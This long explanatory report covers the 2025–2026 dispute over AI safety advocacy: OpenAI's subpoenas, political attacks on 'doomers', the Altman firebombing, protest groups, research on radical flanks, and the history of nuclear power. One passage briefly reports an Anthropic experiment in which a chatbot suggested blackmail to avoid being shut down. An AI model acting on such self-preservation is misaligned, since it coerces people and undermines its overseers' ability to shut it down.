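OpenAI used the courts to put pressure on some of its critics. In August 2025 it served subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on several small nonprofits. One was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had helped draft SB 53, California's AI safety law. Encode had also filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of putting profit above its original mission. A sheriff's deputy brought the papers to Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner,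 according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

OpenAI says it wanted to know whether competitors were behind the groups. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called subpoenas a standard part of litigation and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only submitted comments on how to harmonise the law with other standards. OpenAI's question about funding was reasonable in principle. Musk owned a rival AI company and was suing OpenAI, and a court may need to know whether an apparently independent group is working for one of the parties.

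Calvin replied that Musk does not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He objected most to a demand for all his private communications about SB 53, which California was still debating when the subpoena arrived. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) notes that Tyler Johnston was the Midas Project's only employee. Johnston said OpenAI had in practice asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

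OpenAI's grounds for suspicion were sometimes weak. The head of another group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, and OpenAI took the name as a possible sign of a link to Musk. The elderly owners explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

Kwon published the full list of requests made to Calvin, but this did not calm the critics. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger Zvi accepted that subpoenas are routine but argued that demands this broad were not, particularly of a group that had only filed a supporting brief. He added that the judge had admonished OpenAI for going too far in its search for evidence. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and warned the company against becoming "a frightening power".

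The breadth of the demands is the best evidence for Calvin's view. OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for every message about a state law. But lawyers often demand more than they need, so this does not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. The subpoenas were a burden whatever the motive, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

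Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October 2025 OpenAI had not responded. Musk's lawsuit ended in May 2026. Metz and Rocha report in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead* that the jury found he had sued too late, and it never considered his claims about OpenAI's conduct.

### The White House

Sacks was attacking the advocates' motives long before Coxon resigned. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he and Kwon separately suggested that some safety groups were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Sacks has also blamed the public's negative view of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex," a phrase that shifts the dispute from technology to money and hidden influence.

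The president joined in on September 14, 2026, with his "hoax" post, which dismissed fears of AI "taking over the World". Around the same time, the White House reposted the Pentagon's "Americanism, not effective altruism" message. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also criticised effective altruism by name, according to The Dossier. He had spoken in August at an AI policy event sponsored by Innovation Council Action.

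Trump's word matches the "hoaxes" on the group's removed pages from March, but he had been calling many other things hoaxes for years, so the match does not show that he got it from them. The administration and the industry's political groups also disagreed. In October 2025, NBC News reported that the White House was unhappy with donations to Leading the Future, which supports Democrats as well as Republicans, and Transformer describes Innovation Council as an attempt to solve that problem. These disagreements make a single, centrally run campaign less likely. Several groups with similar interests could have produced much the same attacks.

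By November, Trump's tone had softened. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These remarks were about the technology and did not retract anything the administration had said about the advocates. Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, was still warning that the AI companies' proposals amounted to regulatory capture.

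### Grants, campaign groups and paid videos

The safety side's greatest financial strength is philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's estimated $400 million for AI safety in 2025 is more than three times what Leading the Future had raised by March 2026, though much of Coefficient's money paid for research and training. Each side can therefore truthfully say the other is better funded, depending on which money it counts.

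The Dossier accuses safety donors of creating fake grassroots support, or "astroturf". Its example is Humans First, which campaigns for AI regulation among conservatives. The Dossier reports that the people who legally founded the group worked at the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. In April 2026 Humans First appointed Amy Kremer, a longtime Republican activist, as its chair and said its progressive staff would form a separate organisation. The Dossier took this as proof that conservatives were fronting for left-wing donors.

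Virginia Heffernan answered in The New Republic that activists from effective altruism had helped start Humans First and then handed it over to conservatives, which she considered legitimate coalition-building. The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I’m an AI Zealot* replied that nobody can hand over a movement that arose by itself. That is a fair objection to calling the group a spontaneous uprising, but it does not show that the group's members are insincere, and The Dossier accepts that much conservative scepticism about AI is genuine. A grant to the founders' employer also does not show that the donor planned or controls the group.

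Safety groups pay video creators as well. ControlAI sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's science programme on YouTube, which drew 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme that planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of their content in that time covered AI's effects on society, such as automation or the risk of catastrophe.

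Like the Build American AI campaign, these programmes use the trust that audiences already have in a creator, and they also reward drama. At an event for the fellows, the YouTuber Drew Spartz described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

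However, creators who are paid do not always agree with their funders. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and he has interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel. ControlAI's chief executive also spoke openly about its work with creators, whereas the two parenting influencers did not tell their followers who had paid them.

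No investigation seems to have caught a safety group running fake opponents or using invented journalists. But Johnston, who has done much of the work exposing such tactics, sympathises with the advocates and has concentrated on the industry. The lack of such findings is therefore only weak evidence that safety groups have never used these tactics.

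## Attacks on AI companies and the dispute over alarming language

Critics had long accused AI safety advocates of serving rich donors or large companies. In April 2026 some of them made the more serious accusation that warnings of extinction drive people to violence. A man who had written of humanity's "impending extinction" had just been charged with firebombing the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The advocates condemned the attack but did not accept it as a reason to stop warning people.

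### Two attacks in April 2026

The firebomb briefly set fire to a gate at Altman's San Francisco home on April 10 but hurt nobody, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty Plea* (2026). Soon afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. In its statement *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the US Attorney's Office alleges that he had come to the city to kill Altman and was carrying a document that argued against AI.

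State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty on May 5. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had publicly supported "peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI and had acted because of a mental health crisis, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July, Ward described the crisis as acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, as Rodríguez (2026) reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court*. If he was psychotic, warnings about AI could still have influenced him, since people with psychosis often build their fears around ideas already in circulation, but that influence would be very hard to separate from the illness.

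Four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who had backed a data centre in his district. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were unharmed. The gunman left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to the Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says someone fired shots at his home* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" and had made no arrests. A week later, police had still not given details of a suspect or motive.

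The note suggests anger about data centres, and nothing in the published reports connects the shooting with fear of extinction. The shooting fits better with at least six cases in a year in which people threatened or harassed local officials over AI policy or data centres. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, compiled those cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

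### How PauseAI and Stop AI protest

Moreno-Gama had posted in the online forums of two protest groups, and reporters soon asked both about him. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute. The group organises demonstrations and petitions, lobbies politicians and forbids its members to break the law. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a separate organisation, was on her way to prepare a demonstration on Capitol Hill when the attack happened.

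Stop AI grew out of a disagreement over tactics. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They started Stop AI in 2024. In February 2025, police arrested three of its protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and that September Reichstadter joined a hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* adds that someone from the public defender's office later climbed on stage at an event to serve Altman with a subpoena for the protesters' trial.

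In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of Stop AI's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers told police he had threatened to kill people at OpenAI's offices, and the company ordered staff to shelter in place. In a statement reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI said it had alerted the major AI companies' security teams. The group says it removed both founders that year and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

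Moreno-Gama's connection with the groups was much looser. He joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one ambiguous message, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). He had no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told that it would, and stopped posting.

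PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely because they give frightened people something useful to do and someone to urge restraint. If prosecutors are right about Moreno-Gama, that did not work in his case. But nobody can count the people who might have done something worse without such a group, so one failure is weak evidence against the argument. The Kirchner case is more awkward for Stop AI because he was a founder, though the other leaders reported him.

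### How the press described the attacks

Fortune published an Associated Press story by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, under a headline that called the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer". Goldman's Fortune article introduced PauseAI and Stop AI together as "anti-AI groups facing questions", but explained at length how they differ and quoted both condemning the violence. The headline of Duffy's CNN article, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*, placed the suspect within that movement, although the article described such attacks as the work of a fringe.

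Other journalists treated the violence as part of a wider public anger. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) discussed the firebombing and the Indianapolis shooting together, alongside polls about jobs and complaints about electricity bills. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, acknowledged the suspect's fear of extinction but gave more space to the same everyday grievances. This framing shifts blame from the advocates to the companies, and both articles criticised how AI executives talk about their products. It also makes the apparent motives for the two attacks harder to distinguish.

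Some reports also made the violence look more extensive than it was. On April 12, someone fired a gun near Altman's home, and police arrested two people for negligent discharge. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels to the Industrial Revolution*, wrote that the home had been "attacked twice in three days", although an OpenAI spokesperson had already told Fox News that the gunfire had no connection to Altman. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was angrier that the San Francisco Standard had printed Altman's address and a picture of the house in its report on the gunfire.

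### Who is to blame for the tone

Two days after the firebombing, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". According to NonZero Newsletter, he also singled out the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of "AI panic", told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence.

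Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He complained of "doomers" with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he was describing two extremes and also mocked people who promise everyone a beachside home. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", but after reading Lehane's full remarks he said they had left room for legitimate questions. In September, Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

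Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* accused AI executives of hypocrisy for asking people to calm down after years of saying AI could destroy the world. The extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams makes a related argument in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026), without accusing anyone of bad faith. Her examples of alarming language come mainly from the industry, including Altman's Senate testimony about his "worst fears" and Elon Musk's description of AI as a "fundamental existential risk".

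Abrams argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk, so they become more willing to support or commit extreme acts against whatever they think is causing it. They may also feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Abrams finds this pattern in the Islamic State, in white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and in Ted Kaczynski, who justified nearly 20 years of bombings as necessary to destroy modern technology. A closer parallel is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity.

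These cases show that apocalyptic belief can accompany violence, but they were chosen because violence occurred. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they thought they were living in the end times. Almost none of the people who believe this attack anyone, so the belief alone is a very poor predictor of violence. A warning that reaches tens of millions of people could still push a handful towards violence, and polls and experiments would probably not detect so few people.

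Zvi points out in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nobody knows to what extent PauseAI's rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama and to what extent he sought out a forum that matched his existing fears. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He thinks dismissing people's concerns can itself breed resentment, and gives the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery.

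### The advocates' reply

On the day of the attack, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". Agustín Covarrubias, whose nonprofit Kairos encourages people to work on AI risk, said the movement was not to blame but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as permission for extreme action. Covarrubias wants the movement to work actively against radicalisation.

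Yudkowsky answered the charge of incitement in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Some opponents, he writes, reason that the belief in extinction must be false because it could justify violence. This is the fallacy of appealing to consequences. Whether a superintelligent machine would kill everyone depends on the machine, not on whether someone attacks an executive. If the danger is real, staying silent about it would leave the public unable to ask for protection.

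Yudkowsky also denies that the belief justifies violence. He argues that if one executive or company stopped, others would buy the same chips and hire the same researchers, so only an international ban could work. His critics often quote his 2023 article in TIME, which said governments should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce such a ban. He replies that people can predict and avoid a state's enforcement of a known law, unlike an attack by a man with a bomb. Most people accept that distinction for other laws, but an airstrike on another country could start a war, so it is fair to find the proposal alarming.

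Some readers were uneasy that he spent so long arguing that violence would not work. Zvi calls violence both immoral and ineffective, and says people dwell on its ineffectiveness because almost everyone already agrees that it is immoral. He also describes a trap that some supporters of faster AI development set for the advocates. Advocates would be dangerous if they condoned violence, but when they condemn it, these opponents call them cowards who cannot believe their own warnings.

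A true warning can still be badly phrased, and Zvi partly agrees with the critics about phrasing. He wants advocates to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil" and to stop saying that the companies brought attacks on themselves. But he defends saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, as long as the speaker believes it, because the statement describes cause and effect without assigning moral blame. Abrams asks for a debate based on "facts and not fear". That is good advice about exaggeration, but it doesn't much help someone who thinks extinction is likely, because an accurate account of their view will frighten people however calmly they state it.

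### Experiments on protest and radical flanks

Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that movements often produce a radical flank, a faction with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest, and that its outbursts can make the moderates more credible. Psychologists and sociologists have tested how extreme tactics affect support, though none of the experiments described here concerned AI.

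*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants learned about protests by various movements, including animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump activists. Some protests were mild, while others involved actions such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The more extreme actions attract attention, but they reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Participants identified less with protesters whose actions they thought immoral.

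Stop AI faces this dilemma. Its blockades resemble the highway protests, and the subpoena served on Altman made national headlines. If the results also apply to Stop AI, its tactics reduce sympathy for it and may make some people less willing to limit AI. The overall damage is probably small, because few people are likely to have heard of the group.

A comment under Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which pooled experiments in which people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests. Nonviolent protest modestly increased support for the cause, by 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). Violent protest had no detectable effect on support (−0.04, with an uncertainty range of −0.19 to 0.12). Another commenter objected that few researchers would want to publish a finding that violent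 protest works, which could bias the average.

Even lawful protest can make a message less persuasive. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) asked 228 Americans to describe typical feminists and environmentalists. The descriptions were overwhelmingly negative, portraying activists as eccentric and militant. In another experiment, 140 people read an article about the environment whose author was described as a stereotypical activist who held rallies, as a milder one who organised fundraising events, or not at all. Readers were least willing to adopt greener habits when the stereotypical activist recommended them.

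This suggests that the label "doomer" could make people less receptive to a warning before they have considered it, particularly if headlines apply the word to a man accused of attempted murder. But Bashir and colleagues asked people about changing their own behaviour. Most people could support a law on AI without doing so, and they may therefore care less about who proposes it.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. When another group in the movement used radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more, although the description of the moderate group had not changed. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

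Both results can be right, because Feinberg and colleagues measured support for the movement that used the extreme tactics, while this study measured support for the moderates beside it. PauseAI might look more reasonable next to Stop AI even if the blockades make AI activism in general less popular. But people would have to know that the two groups are separate, and their names are similar, headlines mention them together, and opponents such as Krishnan speak of "the doomers" as one group. This study's result fits the firebombing even less well, because the suspect acted alone and no faction of the movement claimed him.

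All these experiments measured opinion soon after people read a short description, whereas real opinion forms over months of coverage. The firebombing evidently did not turn the public against regulation, which still had overwhelming support in Quinnipiac's poll five months later. The attack's effect on opinion of the advocates is unknown for lack of polls about them.

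## Comparisons with nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Both sides in the dispute over AI cite nuclear power as a warning. Some say irrational fear held back a clean source of energy, while others say a confident industry was badly wrong about safety. The history fits neither account well. American support for nuclear power was slipping, and utilities were cancelling reactors because of their cost, years before the Three Mile Island accident, which usually gets the blame. Pollsters and media researchers have followed nuclear power for decades, so it offers evidence about public opinion that the AI debate still lacks.

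### Before and after Three Mile Island

Early promoters of civilian nuclear power said it would make electricity "too cheap to meter", and a 1956 Disney book introduced children to "our friend, the atom". *'We Are All Harrisburg'* (Del Pero, 2015) reports that the enthusiasm crossed political lines, and that even the radical Students for a Democratic Society hoped in 1962 that nuclear energy would make cities more humane. Construction lagged far behind the publicity. Insurers declined to cover the utilities, so Congress capped the utilities' liability at $560 million in 1957. But between 1966 and 1968, utilities committed to buying 68 reactors, three times as many as in the previous eleven years.

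The first opponents of nuclear power mostly wanted to protect beautiful places, such as a harbour north of San Francisco, and rarely mentioned safety. Del Pero gives four reasons for the industry's troubles in the 1970s: an environmental movement had grown up, the public had lost faith in experts and politicians, utilities had oversold their product, and new laws made plants much harder to license. Opponents learned to use permit hearings and lawsuits to delay construction. The Atomic Energy Commission also both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress ended that conflict of interest by creating a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

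Officials tended to treat doubt as ignorance. In 1971 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, co-wrote a book that complained of widespread "anti-rationalism". American Affairs' *Who Killed Nuclear Energy* (2022) recounts that the commission had covered up an early reactor accident, although it hurt nobody. In 1974 Herbert Kouts, the commission's head of reactor safety, told the Associated Press that preliminary results suggested there would never be a major accident. He put the odds of a major catastrophe at any one reactor at one in a billion years or less. At one in a billion, the 70 or so reactors the United States had by the end of the decade would have one catastrophe every 14 million years.

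On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that an independent review found no convincing evidence of extra cancers in the area in the six years after the accident. But a company spokesman had said there was no risk of a meltdown, and the regulator soon contradicted him. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a power company that hides a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. In the first week, the television networks spent about 40 percent of their evening news time on the accident.

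The share of Americans who supported building more reactors fell from about 60 percent to about 45 percent. *Nuclear Power*, a libertarian essay on the accident, cites a New York Times/CBS News poll in which 56 percent of respondents did not want a plant in their community.

The American nuclear industry's problems started before the accident at Three Mile Island, although a Retro Report documentary shows Congressman Edward Markey saying that the industry "died" there. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that supporters of nuclear power had once outnumbered opponents by three to one in Harris polls, but that the ratio had fallen to two to one by October 1978. The Harvard Crimson's *Stacking the Deck for Disaster* reported in 1982 that utilities had ordered 13 reactors since 1975 and cancelled 50, mainly because of rising construction costs.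 Demand for electricity was also weaker than utilities had expected, which made investors wary.

The head of Exelon, the largest American operator of nuclear plants, gave a similar account in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear power in a carbon-constrained world*. He wrote that the accident added to existing public concern and rising costs, and that inflation, poorly run plants and cheap natural gas then made matters worse.

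### Seven ways of framing the atom

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how the media framed nuclear power. They sampled television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from moments when nuclear power was in the news, from Hiroshima in 1945 to Chernobyl in 1986. They called the frames "packages" because each combines a central idea with the images and catchphrases that evoke it. The table compares their seven packages with the closest equivalents in today's arguments about AI.

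| Package | Claim about nuclear power | Closest claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Society should commit itself to technology and growth | AI will speed up medicine and raise productivity |
| Energy independence | Reactors free the country from foreign oil | America must stay ahead of China |
| Soft paths | People should choose small-scale, renewable energy and waste less | Schools, artists and friends are better off without AI |
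| Not cost effective | Reactors cost more than they are worth | AI is a financial bubble |
| Public accountability | Companies put profit first, and nobody holds them to account | AI's makers admit the dangers and give the public no say |
| Runaway | People have unleashed something they cannot control | AI will escape human control |
| Devil's bargain | The benefits are real, but a terrible price will follow | The same AI could cure diseases and kill everyone |

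For two decades the progress package had almost no competition. When the Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, the national media barely covered it. Nobody had yet given reporters another way to interpret such an event. By 1979 the environmental movement, the oil crisis and protests at building sites had supplied several other interpretations, and the accident at Three Mile Island made public accountability and runaway technology the leading ones. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* cites a Time cover with an ominous picture of the plant and the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Reporters then looked for construction flaws and incompetent managers at other plants.

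The accident could have been framed differently. The British journalist Henry Fairlie, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, applied the progress package to it, writing that "the fail-safe system worked" and that there had been "a scare, but no disaster". He also blamed scare coverage for paralysing the industry, but this overstates the effect of the coverage, since the industry's decline had begun years earlier.

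AI safety advocates mostly use the runaway package. Gamson and Modigliani noticed that it encouraged gallows humour and resignation, since people who believe nobody can control a technology have little reason to campaign against it. The public accountability package lets people blame someone and make specific demands. It also suits current opinion better, because Americans widely distrust the leaders of AI companies and worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

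A news sample can miss what campaigners say. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* applied a similar method to the rhetoric of nuclear power's opponents and divided it into successive stages with names such as "Pandora's Box" and "Devil's Bargain". It concluded that anti-nuclear rhetoric was broader than what reached the media.

### Mazur's hypothesis

The sociologist Allan Mazur argued in the early 1980s that the amount of media coverage matters more than its tone, and that opposition to a technology grows as coverage increases, even if the stories are balanced. One plausible reason is that readers cannot judge a technical dispute, so they take its existence as a sign of danger and prefer to be cautious. If Mazur is right, a scientist who goes on television to reassure people about reactors may increase opposition by prolonging the coverage.

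Some of the history fits the idea that coverage increases fear. Gamson and Modigliani found that support for nuclear power recovered somewhat after publicity about Three Mile Island died down. But accidents cause both coverage and fear, so the two could rise together even if coverage had no effect of its own. Mazur's evidence was also indirect, because he compared the volume of coverage with signs of public reaction such as the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters, which reflect the behavior of activists more than the views of the public.

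Gutteling (2005) writes in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* that researchers cited the hypothesis for two decades before anyone collected new data to test it. Gutteling combined an analysis of media content with data on public reactions, both from an international project on biotechnology. The results did not support the hypothesis, and the few other tests have found a rather weak relationship. Mazur nevertheless devotes a chapter of a later book to what he calls quantity of coverage theory.

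Quinnipiac's figure for Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good barely moved between March and the end of September 2026, despite two weeks of front-page stories about extinction in September. If more coverage alone turned people against a technology, the figure should have risen. This is a crude test, because the polls were far enough apart to miss a brief change and many people had made up their minds before September. Still, the result does not support Mazur, and it should make both advocates and their opponents less confident that publicity by itself changes opinion.

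### Experts, journalists and dread

The political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter instead attributed the decline to the public hearing from the wrong scientists. Their surveys found that journalists at leading national outlets were much more doubtful about nuclear power than the scientists who studied it. Cohen and Lichter's *Nuclear Power* reports a related survey from October 1980, answered by 274 people who made or influenced nuclear policy. Among independent experts, 95 percent supported nuclear power and 69 percent wanted to develop it rapidly. The figures for a separate group of 279 energy scientists were almost the same. All the activists wanted to halt development, and two-thirds wanted to dismantle existing plants.

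The Christian Science Monitor's *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?* described a pre-Chernobyl poll in which 1,000 scientists and engineers endorsed the safety of American nuclear plants by about six to one. The article argues that antinuclear scientists were far more willing to speak in public, so reporters and readers saw an even split when a large majority considered the plants safe.

This explains well how a false impression can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the majority was right. The survey covered only 12 activists, and some of the experts classed as independent worked at national laboratories or for firms that served the industry. Cohen and Lichter concede that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's enthusiasm might reflect regulatory capture. They also reject the idea that activists must be irrational. The activists ranked environmental, social and moral questions above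 technical and economic ones, so cost-benefit figures were unlikely to persuade them.

The argument from nuclear power and genetically modified crops does not transfer easily to AI, because the press is not hiding a consensus that AI is safe. Many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey took the risk of extinction seriously, and as many wanted slower progress as wanted faster progress. Critics can still fairly complain that reporters favour frightened insiders over calm ones.

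*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, examines why laypeople and experts disagree so much about danger. It describes studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities, which tended to cluster into two groups, "dread" and "unknown." Hazards score high on dread when they seem uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and endanger people other than those who benefit. They score high on unknown when they are new, invisible, and slow to do damage. Nuclear power scored very high on both. When asked to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th, far below cars.

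In *Communicating Risk*, Friedman, Gorney and Egolf (1987) cite a finding that only terrorism and warfare evoked more dread than nuclear power. Experts' rankings of risks closely followed the expected number of deaths a year, while laypeople also cared about catastrophes, future generations and whether anyone had consulted them, so Slovic did not think the public was simply wrong.

The name "nuclear power" may contribute to people's fear of the technology. Naked Capitalism's *Are You Biased Against Nuclear Power?* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers gave people accurate information about the risks and benefits of several energy sources. People chose more nuclear power when the researchers hid which source was which.

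Extinction by AI has nearly every quality that Slovic associated with dread. Everyday AI use has few of them because it is familiar and voluntary, and accidents usually harm one person at a time. This may be why Americans use AI more every year and still tell pollsters that it threatens human survival. But familiarity has not made them like it more, since pessimism has risen along with use.

### Nuclear power recovers while data centres become unpopular

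Nuclear power has since regained much of its lost support. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that 46 percent of Americans want the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since Gallup first asked in 2013. In Gallup's earlier polls, the share fell as low as 32 percent, in 2019. Democrats account for much of the recent increase, and the parties now differ less over nuclear power than over any other energy source. Bisconti Research, a polling firm with ties to the industry, reports in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* that 57 percent gave American plants high marks for safety in 2021, up from 35 percent in 1984.

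Grist's *Nisbet on framing nuclear* reports that the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet expected support for nuclear power to grow as time passed without a new accident and as worries about global warming and energy independence increased. Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited* describes the historian Spencer Weart's finding that nuclear fear began to decline after 1986, partly because relations between the United States and the Soviet Union improved, with better reactors playing little part.

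People can still approve of nuclear power in principle without wanting a reactor nearby. In March 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults whether they would favour or oppose a nuclear plant in their area, and asked about an AI data centre in nearly the same words. The table gives the percentage who opposed each.

| Group | Nuclear plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 53 | 71 |
| Men | 38 | 68 |
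| Women | 67 | 76 |
| Aged 18–34 | 47 | 74 |
| Aged 55 and over | 59 | 69 |
| Republicans | 43 | 63 |
| Democrats | 57 | 75 |

Fortune (2026) took the result as a sign that Cold War nuclear anxiety was gone. Most of the difference comes from men and younger adults, many of whom would accept a reactor but not a data centre. Women and older people dislike both. The 71 percent is also higher than the share who opposed a local nuclear plant in the poll taken just after Three Mile Island, though that question was worded differently.

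Several reports added that opposition to a local nuclear plant has not exceeded 63 percent since 2001. This is true of Gallup's polls, but Gallup has asked the question only six times, five of them between 2001 and 2007, so it has no data from the years after the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan.

The comparison does not show that Americans fear AI more than radiation, either. According to The Decoder's *Americans would rather live next to a nuclear plant than an AI* (2026), opponents of data centres mention water and energy use, pollution and higher utility bills. These are ordinary objections to a large industrial site nearby and have little to do with dread. Gallup's questions also reminded people that a nuclear plant would provide electricity, which everyone needs, and that a data centre would support AI, which many dislike.

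### Did fear block a useful technology?

Opponents of AI regulation often treat nuclear power as a great lost opportunity. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen blamed the halt of nuclear power on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid possible harms before they are certain. He called this perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime. Steven Pinker, who calls AI doom preposterous, has said that "unfounded fears" explain public reluctance about nuclear power, according to The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*. The environmental writers Mark Lynas and Michael Shellenberger make similar claims about nuclear power.

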